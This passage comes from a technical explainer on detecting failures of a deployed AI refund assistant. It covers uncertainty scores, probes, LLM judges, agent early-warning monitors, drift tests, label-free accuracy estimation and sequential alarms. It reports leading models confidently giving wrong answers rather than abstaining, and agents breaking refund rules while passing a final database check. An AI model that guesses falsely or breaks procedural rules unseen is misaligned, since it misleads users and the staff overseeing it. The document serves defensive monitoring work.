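| SelfCheckGPT | 0.642 | 0.743 | 0.660 | 0.602 | 0.762 | 0.709 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.606 | 0.644 | 0.647 | 0.591 | 0.668 | 0.696 |
| NCI | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.744 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.782 |
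| fDBD | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.762 | 0.725 | 0.772 | 0.782 |

The gains over perplexity come with almost no added run time. Generating a token took 31.9 milliseconds without any detector and 32.7 with fDBD. Semantic entropy did worse than perplexity in all six columns, probably because correct solutions to a reasoning problem can differ widely and are hard to group. It was originally used for short factual answers, where Liu and colleagues concede that their method's advantage can shrink. Drawing more samples might not have helped much, since going from three to ten raised SelfCheckGPT's AUROC on AQuA only from 0.660 to 0.665.

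The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, and fDBD's AUROC there was between 0.65 and 0.81. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, the two new scores reached 0.68 on the small Llama model, while perplexity reached 0.64. All three scores measure the model's uncertainty, so they give little sign of an error when the model is highly confident in a false answer.

### Probes on internal activations

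A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that predicts from a model's activations whether an answer is wrong. Engineers train it on past answers labelled right or wrong. It adds little computation at run time and can in principle catch an error that the model repeats every time, if the activations differ from those behind correct answers. Engineers can instead train a probe to predict semantic entropy from a single reply, which avoids repeated sampling but still misses errors that the model repeats every time.

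A probe's weakness is its training data. Liu and colleagues note that such trained detectors can be sensitive to distribution shift. The shop's probe would have been trained on conversations about the older products, so the signs of error it learned might not apply to the new line. A change of policy would also make some of its training labels wrong.

### External checks

A program can run generated code against tests, or check the payment system to see whether a refund the assistant announced was actually made. Such a check doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so it catches a false announcement however often the model repeats it. The check is easy to run, but an engineer has to write one for each kind of claim. For example, the payment record can't show whether the assistant was right to refuse a refund. That requires a second check based on the refund policy, and somebody must update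 the check whenever the policy changes.

A check of the final result can also miss errors in earlier steps. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 359 simulated retail conversations, 265 of which had passed a benchmark's database check. They wrote five further rules for how the agent should act, and found that it broke at least one in 21 of the 265 conversations that passed. In six of those 21, it broke the refund rule, which requires the agent to retrieve the order first and to pay only to the original payment method or the customer's gift card.

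### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output. It can read free text and apply a criterion written in ordinary language, such as "the reply states the correct return window", without training examples. In 2023, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4's preferences between pairs of answers matched people's over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They also described judges' biases towards answers in a particular position in the pair, longer answers, and answers written by the same model as the judge. Judging requires at least one extra model call per answer. An operator can reduce position bias by running each comparison in both orders, but this doubles the number of judging calls.

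A judge works best when it can check the answer against sources such as the current policy and the order record. Without them, it may make the same mistake as the assistant, and this probably happens more often when both come from the same model family. The reliability of P(True), where a model judges its own answer, also depends on the model. It was a fair signal for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but for the smaller Llama model it was close to guessing on two tests and clearly worse than guessing on the third. The shop should therefore compare the judge's verdicts with staff labels on a sample of conversations, and it can use the same labels to correct the judge's estimates.

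### Warning before an agent's run ends

An agent may take dozens of steps, and it may already have done something like pay a refund by the time a judge reads its final answer. Huang and colleagues built PrefixGuard to estimate, after each step, the probability that the run will fail within the next H steps. It learns from records of past runs and the final verdict on each, so nobody has to mark the step that went wrong. In training, a step counts as a warning case if the run failed and at most H steps remained.

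A program sorts the record of each step into seven fields, including the tool, its arguments and its result. The monitor converts the words in those fields into a vector that gives distinctive words more weight. It then estimates the probability that the step belongs to each of 16 or 32 learned event types, and feeds these probabilities to a small recurrent network that carries a summary of all earlier steps. No language model runs during monitoring. The alert threshold is meant to flag at most 10% of successful runs.

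The researchers used about 62,000 recorded runs from four benchmarks. The table gives results for the shortest warning horizon (three steps) and for an unlimited one. Lead is the average share of a failed run that remained after the first alert, counting failed runs with no alert as zero.

| Benchmark | Horizon | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 3 steps | 51.4% | 7.4% | 3.5% |
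| | Unlimited | 65.7% | 9.1% | 40.1% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 3 steps | 99.7% | 12.3% | 16.5% |
| | Unlimited | 87.8% | 10.8% | 55.3% |
| SkillsBench (varied tasks) | 3 steps | 74.1% | 9.0% | 5.9% |
| | Unlimited | 69.6% | 10.1% | 56.0% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 3 steps | 96.4% | 9.5% | 22.4% |
| | Unlimited | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.3% |

In one telephone-support run that failed at step 20, the alert came at step 13, and the agent kept repeating repairs without changing the phone's network mode. An older method for finding anomalies in logs flagged every failed run on three of the benchmarks, but with a lead of only 4% to 8%, which was too short to be much use.

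Huang and colleagues also had an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, score 200 steps on each benchmark at the three-step horizon. They measured average precision, on which chance performance roughly equals the share of warning cases in the data. On τ²-Bench the judge reached 0.40 and PrefixGuard 0.70. On SkillsBench the judge reached 0.08, which is about chance, and PrefixGuard 0.59. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the judge, because a step well before the end counts as safe even if the fatal mistake is already visible, and only PrefixGuard had learned from examples how close a run was to its end.

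Every task in the test data also appeared in the training data, and the researchers did not measure performance on unseen tasks or agents. These figures are therefore best read as an upper estimate for the shop's new line.

### Abstention and the risk-coverage curve

With a doubt score U, the shop can let the assistant abstain and hand the case to staff whenever U exceeds a threshold t. Coverage is the share of cases the assistant still answers, P(U ≤ t), and selective risk is its error rate on those cases, P(wrong | U ≤ t). Plotting risk against coverage for every t gives the risk-coverage curve. As coverage drops from 100%, the risk falls steeply if the score is good and stays level if it is useless.

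Suppose the shop's score has an AUROC of 0.76, about what fDBD achieved on mathematics, and the scores for right answers and for wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

| Cases handed to staff each day | Coverage | Failures left | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 640 | 1.28% |
| The 2,634 most doubtful | 94.7% | 474 | 1.00% |
| The 19,630 most doubtful | 60.7% | 152 | 0.50% |
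| All 2,000 about the new line | 96.0% | 240 | 0.50% |

Staff would have to take nearly 20,000 cases a day to get back to the old error rate if they selected cases by this score, but only 2,000 if they took the whole new line. Knowing which group of cases is failing is therefore much more useful than having an imperfect doubt score, though the score is the only option while nobody knows which group it is.

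### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods use past labelled cases to choose a threshold that meets a stated guarantee, whatever the model or the distribution of its scores. PrefixGuard uses a conformal method to limit false alarms, with a sorting rule much like that of an OOD detector. It takes the highest risk score from each of n successful runs, sorts these scores from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold just above the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. With 718 successful runs and α = 10%, that is the 648th score. A new successful run then triggers an alert with probability at most 10%.

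The limit applies on average over possible calibration sets, so the share of successful runs flagged at one particular threshold can exceed it. On τ²-Bench, PrefixGuard flagged between 10.8% and 13.1% of successful runs, depending on the horizon.

A related method, conformal risk control, limits the errors themselves. Let m(t) be the number of n calibration cases that the assistant would both answer and get wrong at threshold t. The shop picks the highest t for which

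(m(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected share of all future cases that the assistant answers wrongly is then at most α. With 1,000 labelled conversations and α = 1%, the shop can allow at most nine wrong answers among those conversations.

Both guarantees require past and future cases to be exchangeable, and under distribution shift they are not. If the shop calibrated before the launch, its 1,000 conversations would contain about five failures, fewer than nine, so the method would let the assistant answer everything. After the launch the assistant would fail on 1.28% of conversations, above the promised 1%, with no sign that the guarantee no longer held. Fresh labels from current traffic would restore the overall limit, but the assistant could still fail far more often than 1% on the new line, because the guarantee covers only the average over all cases.

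### How often leading models guess

A language model can also abstain without any outside score, by replying that it does not know. The firm Artificial Analysis tests this with a benchmark that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. A revised version of October 2026 dropped questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what it calls the hallucination rate as

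wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate is the proportion of wrong answers among the questions that a model does not answer correctly.

The rate differs widely between leading models. In November 2026 it was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). On the same measure, Artificial Analysis lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, both at 4%.

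A model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort had the benchmark's best net score, 67, and answered 79% of the questions correctly. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its rate would then be about 57% (12 of the 21% it did not answer correctly), close to Astra's.

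The benchmark tests recall of facts, but the refund assistant reads a policy and an order record, so the shop would need its own version of the test. The shop could give the assistant stored conversations with the delivery date removed from the order record, and count how often the assistant still decides the case.

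## Estimating a loss of accuracy without labels

A change too small to notice in any single conversation may still shift the average over a batch. The rise in the OOD detector's daily flags after the launch is one example. Batch methods compare recent inputs with a reference batch, such as conversations from the weeks before the launch. Drift tests check whether the inputs have changed. Other methods estimate the new error rate, using labels (correct answers) only for the reference batch.

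### Three drift tests

A two-sample test measures how much two batches differ and raises an alarm if a difference that large would occur by chance less than, say, 5% of the time.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses one number per input, such as the length of the customer's message. If F_P(v) and F_Q(v) are the shares of reference and recent inputs with a value of at most v, the test statistic is

D = max_v |F_P(v) − F_Q(v)|.

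If 50% of reference messages and 58% of recent ones have at most 200 characters, D is at least 0.08. For inputs with many features, engineers can test each feature separately and apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests to keep the overall rate of false alarms at or below 5%.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all features at once. It uses a kernel such as k(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖²/σ), which is close to 1 for similar inputs and close to 0 for very different ones. With x and x′ from the reference batch and z and z′ from the recent one,

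MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(z, z′) − 2 × average k(x, z).

If both batches come from the same distribution, inputs are about as similar across batches as within them, and the result is near zero. To estimate how large the result could be by chance, a program repeatedly combines the two batches, splits them at random and recomputes the result. The number of pairs to compare grows from about 2 million for two batches of 1,000 inputs to about 5 billion for two batches of 50,000.

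Engineers can also train a classifier to tell old data from new. They train it on half of the old data and half of the new, then test it on the rest. If nothing has changed, its accuracy should be about 50%. They can then rank the recent inputs by how confidently the classifier labels them as new, which helps staff see what is different.

*Failing Loudly* compared such tests on simulated shifts in images. The best method ran the images through an existing classifier and applied Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests to its output probabilities. It detected 47% of shifts when given 100 images and 79% when given 10,000. A classifier trained to tell old images from new detected 21% and 67% with the same numbers of images.

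### Why large batches trigger harmless alarms

For two batches of size n, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raises an alarm at the 5% level when D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). This threshold is 0.061 for batches of 1,000 and 0.0086 for batches of 50,000. With a full day of the shop's traffic in each batch, the test would raise an alarm if the share of messages with at most 200 characters rose from 50% to 52%, perhaps because more customers were writing on their phones. As n grows, the threshold falls towards zero, so any real difference eventually triggers an alarm.

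Smaller batches would avoid some of these alarms but could also miss the new product line. Suppose a classifier labels every conversation about the new line as recent and all others as reference. It would be right about all the reference conversations and 4% of the recent ones, so its accuracy would be 52%. On 1,000 test conversations, guessing would do at least that well about 11% of the time. On 50,000, guessing would almost never do that well, so the test would raise an alarm. But it would also raise an alarm if 4% of messages had a harmless new footer from the shop's phone app.

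*Failing Loudly* found real examples of this. In one, the reference photographs showed objects from one side and the new photographs showed them from the other. The tests detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The tests also found a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. The p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, but the difference was harmless.

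### Why inputs alone cannot reveal the error rate

Consider again the jacket bought 20 days ago, before and after the shop cuts its return window from 30 days to 14 without updating the assistant.

| | Customer's request | Assistant's reply | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | Return a jacket bought 20 days ago | Refund approved | Refund approved |
| After the change | Return a jacket bought 20 days ago | Refund approved | Refund refused |

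The request, the reply, and the assistant's confidence and activations are the same in both rows. Any method that uses only these must give the same result for both, even though the error rate on such requests has gone from 0% to 100%. No method can detect a pure change in P(Y|X) from inputs alone.

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that even complete knowledge of P and of the new inputs is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy without an assumption that fixes the new P(Y|X). They also showed that no single method can work for every kind of shift, because different assumptions can give different error rates for the same data.

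For example, suppose a shop uses a simple classifier that approves a refund claim if the courier reported a problem and refuses it otherwise. The shop has labels for 1,000 past claims.

| | Valid claims | Invalid claims |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 450 | 100 |
| Refused | 50 | 400 |

The classifier approved 55% of these claims, with an error rate of 15%. The next month it approved 76%. The approvals alone cannot show whether the cause was label shift or covariate shift. If it was label shift, a larger share of claims was valid and the error rate fell to 12%. If it was covariate shift, couriers were reporting more problems and the error rate rose to 16.5%.

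### Correcting for label shift

The figure of 12% comes from a method that Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, developed for modern classifiers. Epidemiologists had published a similar correction in 1966. It assumes that P(X|Y) has not changed, so the classifier still approves 90% of valid claims and 20% of invalid ones. If q is the new share of valid claims, then

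0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.76,

which gives q = 0.8. The classifier wrongly refuses 10% of the valid claims and wrongly approves 20% of the invalid ones, so its error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%.

With more classes, the same calculation uses the confusion matrix C, whose entry Cᵢⱼ is the share of reference cases of class j that the classifier assigned to class i. If μ lists how often the classifier now predicts each class, the new class shares are

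q = C⁻¹μ.

The classifier can be inaccurate or badly calibrated, but the matrix must be invertible and the reference data must include every class that now occurs. The estimate becomes unstable if the classifier can barely tell the classes apart. If it approved 55% of valid claims and 45% of invalid ones, an error of one percentage point in the measured approval rate would change q by ten points. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes an estimator that did better than an established one on two image datasets but also assumes that P(X|Y) is fixed.

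### Reweighting for covariate shift

The figure of 16.5% assumes instead that P(Y|X) has not changed. Among the reference claims, 18.2% of approvals and 11.1% of refusals were wrong, so the new error rate is 0.76 × 18.2% + 0.24 × 11.1% = 16.5%. The general method, importance weighting, gives more weight to reference cases that resemble the recent inputs:

R(Q) = average over P of w(x) × 1{f(x) ≠ y}, with w(x) = Q(x)/P(x).

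Here f(x) is the system's answer, and 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Engineers can estimate the weights with a classifier that distinguishes old data from new. If the old and new batches are the same size and the classifier gives a reference case an 80% probability of being new, that case's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

A few reference cases with very large weights can dominate the estimate. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) presents PAPE, which uses the weights to recalibrate the system's confidence for the recent inputs and then computes the expected error rate from that confidence. The researchers tested it on US census data with 959 combinations of dataset and model, in batches of 2,000. Measured in units of the accuracy's normal sampling variation, the average error was 1.62 for assuming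 no change in accuracy, 1.04 for importance weighting and 0.97 for PAPE. If accuracy had varied only by chance, assuming no change would have given an average error of about 0.8, so PAPE came fairly close to what is possible. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) reduces the variation in the weights by choosing the distribution closest to P that still matches selected statistics of the new data.

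None of these methods can weight an input that P never produced. If no labelled conversation resembles those about the new product line, reweighting the old conversations cannot show how the assistant handles that product line.

### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues' own method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), uses the system's confidence s(x). On the reference data, it chooses the threshold t for which

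share of reference inputs with s(x) < t = R(P).

It then estimates the new error rate as

R(Q) ≈ share of recent inputs with s(x) < t.

Suppose the shop has 10,000 labelled conversations, 50 of them failures. It sets t so that 50 conversations fall below it. If 110 of the next 10,000 fall below t, the estimated failure rate is 1.1%. ATC assumes that the number of conversations below t still matches the number of failures after the shift, though they need not be the same conversations.

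Garg and colleagues showed when this holds in a simplified model, where a classifier uses one reliable feature and one shortcut. ATC stays accurate if only the shortcut's reliability changes, but it can underestimate the error rate if the values of the reliable feature move closer together. ATC also needs the classifier to give the reliable feature some weight. The system that checks only for a photograph has a confidence of 0.95 on every input, so ATC's estimate would not change when the system's accuracy fell to 30%.

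### Disagreement between two models

Engineers can also train the same kind of model twice with different random settings and count how often the two models, f and f′, disagree on recent inputs:

R(Q) ≈ share of recent inputs with f(x) ≠ f′(x).

Disagreement between models matches their error rate if the models are calibrated as a group. Suppose that 80% of the models would approve a refund for each request of a certain kind, and approval is correct for 80% of those requests. A randomly chosen model is then wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%, and two randomly chosen models disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. If a new policy makes approval wrong for all these requests, the error rate rises to 80%, but the models still disagree 32% of the time. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that agreement can even increase while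 predictions are consistently wrong. Its method compares the system with a separate foundation model (a large, broadly trained model), which may be less likely to make the same mistakes.

Garg and colleagues compared these methods on many datasets. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The average confidence method estimates accuracy as the system's mean confidence. A new subpopulation is a type of object that belongs to a known class but is missing from the training data, such as an unfamiliar breed of dog.

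| Shift | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected photographs | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, familiar subpopulations | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subpopulations | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subpopulations | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC did best in every row, but on the census data it scored 1.58, barely better than assuming no change. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) found that average confidence often beat more complex methods on synthetic data and that the ranking depended heavily on the case.

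The shop's overall failure rate rose by 0.78 percentage points. In most of these tests, even the best method's typical error was larger than that. Within the new line, the failure rate is 20%, compared with 0.5% before the launch, and an estimate that was wrong by 11 points would still show the increase. The shop should run these methods on each product line separately. The experiments tested classifiers, though, so their results may not apply well to a conversational agent.

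### How D3M detects harmful shifts

An operator may not need an exact error rate to decide whether to investigate. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), which is designed to raise an alarm only when a shift has probably made the model worse. It looks for alternative models that fit the old data about as well as the deployed one but give different answers on the new data. For example, a rule based on photographs and a rule based on the description of the damage may agree on almost every old claim. If they often disagree on claims about a new product, the operator cannot tell from the old data which rule is right for that product.

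Engineers train a neural network whose last layer outputs a probability distribution over logits for each input, instead of a single set of logits. The deployed model averages the class probabilities over this distribution and returns the most likely class. Engineers can use random draws from the distribution in place of predictions from alternative models, so they don't have to train those models separately.

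**Calibrate.** A program draws a batch of m familiar inputs that were not used in training and records the deployed model's answer ȳᵢ to each. It then draws K alternative sets of answers ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ and finds the set that disagrees most with the deployed model. The maximum disagreement rate is

φ = max_k (1/m) Σᵢ 1{ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ}.

In the experiments, K was 5,000, and the program repeated the procedure to collect 1,000 values of φ. These values show how much disagreement to expect when nothing has changed.

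**Deploy.** The program collects m recent inputs, computes their maximum disagreement rate φ̃ in the same way, and raises an alarm if

φ̃ ≥ the (1 − α) quantile of the stored values.

The false positive rate should be about α if the data have not changed, as with an OOD detector's threshold. At this stage, D3M needs neither labels nor the original training data.

D3M was tested on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. For UCI Heart Disease, the model was trained on data from patients in Cleveland and Hungary and tested on patients in Switzerland and Long Beach. CIFAR-10.1 contains new photographs collected to resemble the CIFAR-10 training set. For Camelyon17, the model had to detect cancer in tissue slides from a hospital not included in its training data. The table gives the share of shifted batches that triggered an alarm.

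| Inputs per batch | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Heart Disease: D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% |
| UCI Heart Disease: best other method | 24% | 57% | 98% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10.1: D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10.1: best other method | 37% | 54% | 83% | – | – |
| Camelyon17: D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Camelyon17: best other method | 97% | 100% | 96% | – | – |

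Among the other methods, Detectron usually did best. It is an older disagreement method that needs the training data and further training during deployment. Drift tests did poorly on CIFAR-10.1. A classifier trained to tell old photographs from new ones raised an alarm for 4% of batches of 50 photographs, and a version of MMD did so for 5%.

These results are probably better than an operator should expect. The researchers chose D3M's settings partly by how well they detected the harmful shifts, which an operator cannot do before a shift happens. They also kept only runs with a false positive rate below 10% on familiar data. Even so, results on the heart data varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for batches of 50.

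A harmless shift better tests whether D3M can do more than detect change. The experiments used records of over 200,000 patients from seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later half-year periods, and D3M kept its false positive rate low at a nominal level of 5%, while other methods raised more false alarms. In a second experiment, the model was trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and then given growing shares of patients over 85. Its performance fell clearly, and D3M and the other methods all detected the change.

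D3M's guarantees assume that the correct answer to each input has not changed, so the method could miss a change such as a new return window. It can also fail if the deployed model was poorly trained. Alternative models may then disagree with the deployed model as much on familiar inputs as on new ones, in which case D3M detects a harmful shift hardly more often than it raises false alarms, regardless of batch size.

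### Separating population changes from data faults

Importance weighting can also give wrong estimates when the data pipeline changes but the customers do not. Leest and colleagues showed this with a model that predicts which users will leave a music streaming service. They simulated a failed link between two data tables by setting the recorded activity of a random half of users to zero. Importance weighting treated these users as inactive and therefore likely to leave, although many were still listening. Leest and colleagues compared it with optimal transport, which matches each recent record to a labelled reference record and assumes that the correct answers have stayed the same. The table gives the error in the estimated F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall.

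| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The link failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked when its assumption was right and did worse than assuming no change when it was wrong. Leest and colleagues' solution, counterfactual model testing, reproduces both kinds of change on labelled reference data:

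1. The pipeline logs how it produced each feature, for example whether a link succeeded or how old a stored value was.
2. Engineers compare these logs between the reference and recent periods to find faults.
3. They introduce the same faults into the reference data. If age is missing from 60% of recent records, they delete it from 60% of reference records and fill the gaps as the live pipeline would.
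4. They reweight the reference records to match the recent population, using only features that the faults did not affect.
5. They run the model on the altered records and score it against the known labels.

The benefit of repairing a fault can be estimated by running the test again without that fault and comparing the scores. The method assumes that when the population changes, records with the same values for the unaffected features still have the same distribution of other features and correct answers.

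On twelve benchmark datasets with simulated missing data, assuming no change gave an average error of 0.048 in the estimated F1 score, and importance weighting gave 0.040. Reproducing both the faults and the population change reduced the error to 0.026. This combined method also gave the best estimates in most other tests, but on loan defaults with missing data, assuming no change gave a better F1 estimate.

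In a twelve-week simulation of the streaming service, repairing the largest fault would not always have helped most. In week 6, a link to user profiles failed for many records, but repairing it would have helped little, while correcting a wrong table of payment types would have helped most. In week 12, updating old activity data would have lowered the F1 score. The method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of users leaving nearly doubled. All the faults in these experiments were simulated, and in the main tests the researchers assumed that engineers had already identified them.

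The refund shop could use the same approach if delivery dates started to disappear from its order records. It would delete the dates from the same share of labelled conversations, run the assistant on them with payments disabled, and count the additional failures. It could not estimate the failure rate on the new product line this way, because all its labelled conversations predate the launch.

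## Raising an alarm over time with few labels

D3M and other methods that use no labels cannot detect a shift that changes only the correct answers, so the shop also needs people to check some conversations. Suppose staff label 500 random conversations a day, which takes 25 hours of work at three minutes each. On average, they will find 2.5 failures a day before the launch and 6.4 after it. The daily count varies by chance, and the shop checks it every day.

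### Why a daily test produces false alarms

The simplest rule raises an alarm when one day's sample contains at least some fixed number of failures. The binomial distribution gives the chances.

| Alarm at | False alarm on any one day before the launch | At least one false alarm in 30 days | Alarm on the first day after the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 failures | 4.2% | 72% | 62% |
| 7 failures | 1.4% | 34% | 46% |
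| 8 failures | 0.4% | 12% | 31% |

With a threshold of six, the rule meets the usual 5% standard each day but will probably raise a false alarm within a month. A stricter threshold only delays a false alarm. With a threshold of eight, the chance of one within a year is 78%.

Combining the labels from all days does not help if the shop applies an ordinary test to the total after each new label, because every check is another chance for a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with a stream whose mean never changed and an ordinary lower confidence bound that should be too high only 10% of the time. Under repeated checking, the share of runs in which the bound had been too high at least once soon passed 10%. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested the common industry practice of rerunning a 5% test on a rolling window with every new observation, and found that it raised false alarms on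 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

The shop could apply a Bonferroni correction that allots 6/(π²i²) of the 5% to the i-th check, since these shares add up to 1. But this correction doesn't account for the overlap in data between successive tests, which share most of it, and Podkopaev and Ramdas found that it gave looser bounds than methods designed for continuous checking.

### Betting against an acceptable failure rate

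A test martingale treats monitoring as a series of bets. The shop picks the highest failure rate it will accept, m, and bets that the real rate is higher. Under the relative limit from the first section, m is 0.75%. The shop starts with an imaginary capital of 1. If Eᵢ is 1 when conversation i failed and 0 otherwise, the capital after t labels is

M_t = ∏ᵢ (1 + λᵢ(Eᵢ − m)).

The stake λᵢ lies between 0 and 1/m and may depend on earlier labels, but not on the label about to arrive. If the real failure rate is at most m, the capital does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then gives

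P(M_t ever reaches 1/δ) ≤ δ.

To see why, suppose the shop stops as soon as its capital reaches 1/δ. Its expected capital is then at least 1/δ times the probability of reaching that level. Since the expected capital cannot exceed the starting capital of 1, that probability is at most δ. The shop can therefore check after every label, indefinitely, and raise an alarm when the capital reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

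If the failure rate has risen to 1.28%, the best stake is λ = 0.712, which multiplies the capital by 1.707 for each failure and by 0.9947 for each acceptable conversation. A shop that does not know the new rate can estimate it from earlier labels or average the capital over several stakes. At a 1.28% failure rate, the capital slightly more than doubles on a typical day and reaches 20 in about four days. An alarm at the end of the first day requires at least 11 failures, which has only a 6% chance of happening. The daily rule with a threshold of six has a 62% chance of raising an alarm that day, but it keeps producing false alarms for as long as it is used.

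For a new failure rate r, the number of labels needed is roughly ln(1/δ)/h, where

h = r ln(r/m) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − m)).

For the shop, h is 0.00156, so it needs about 1,925 labels.

A confidence sequence comes from placing the same kind of bet against every possible value of m at once. Its lower bound L_t is the smallest m for which the capital has not yet reached 1/δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, L_t never exceeds the true rate.

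### The alarm rule

Podkopaev and Ramdas raise an alarm as soon as

L_t > U + ε,

where L_t is the lower bound on the live error rate R(Q), U is an upper bound on the original error rate R(P) from a fixed set of labelled cases, and ε is the tolerance. The relative version replaces the right side with (1 + ε)U. If the shift is benign, a false alarm requires either that L_t exceeds R(Q) at some point or that U is below R(P). If these have probabilities of at most δ_T and δ_S, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_T + δ_S. The guarantee holds for every kind of shift, including concept shift, because the rule uses the actual errors.

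In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas gave corrupted images to a network trained on clean handwritten digits and set the alarm's tolerance at ten percentage points. Moving the digit within the frame, which hardly affects a person's ability to read it, was the only corruption that was consistently harmful. Others, such as a zigzag drawn across the image, visibly changed it but did not consistently trigger the alarm.

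When failures are rare, uncertainty about the original rate can cause long delays. Suppose the shop found 50 failures in 10,000 reference conversations. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound whose margin does not shrink when failures are rare, adds 1.36 percentage points to the observed 0.5% at δ_S = 2.5%. An exact binomial bound gives U = 0.66%, which still raises the relative limit from 0.75% to 0.99% and the typical delay from about four days to about 19. The method also allows an absolute limit, so the shop can avoid the extra delay by choosing 0.75% in advance.

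### Delay against false alarms

A long quiet period before the shift also delays the alarm. If the error rate varies over time, the lower bound applies to the average since monitoring began. If the shop started monitoring 30 days before the launch, that average would not pass 0.75% until the 15th day after the launch. The betting capital has a similar problem because it shrinks while failures are rare.

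One remedy is to start a new test every day and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, analyses a simpler version that resets the capital to 1 whenever it falls below 1. With daily checks and an alarm at capital A, the average time to a false alarm is at least A days. The shop loses the guarantee that it will probably never have a false alarm, but a quiet period no longer delays a later alarm.

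| Alarm at capital | Average time to a false alarm | Typical delay after the launch |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | at least 30 days | 4 days |
| 365 | at least 1 year | 8 days |
| 3,650 | at least 10 years | 11 days |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about three days to the delay. The shop has to weigh an unnecessary investigation against roughly 390 additional failures for each day the problem continues.

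### Replacing labels with an error estimator

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapted the alarm rule for systems whose live labels never arrive. They train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error from the input. On labelled reference data, they then choose one threshold for a high true error and another for a high predicted error. They look for the pair that catches the most high-error cases while keeping wrong flags below 20% of all flags. In use, the monitor counts flagged cases and relies on the inequality

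share of live cases with high error ≥ share of live cases flagged − share of reference cases flagged wrongly.

This holds if the share of cases wrongly flagged is no higher among live cases than among reference cases. Amoukou and colleagues found that this assumption held in only about half of their experiments, though violations were often smaller than one percentage point.

On simulated shifts in four tabular datasets, the method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Simply putting the predicted errors into the original rule detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. On census data from different states and years, the method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false.

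The shop's new product line breaks the assumption if the shop uses its OOD detector to flag likely failures. Wrong flags made up 0.995% of all conversations before the launch and 2.88% after it. The detector now flags 3.36% of conversations, so the inequality puts the failure rate at 2.37% or more, but the true rate is 1.28%. The detector would flag just as many conversations if the assistant handled the new line perfectly, and the alarm would then be false.

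### Prediction-powered estimates

A small number of labels can correct such a proxy instead of trusting it. Let E be the true error on a case and F the proxy's verdict, with 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The true error rate is the average of E, and

average E = average F + average (E − F).

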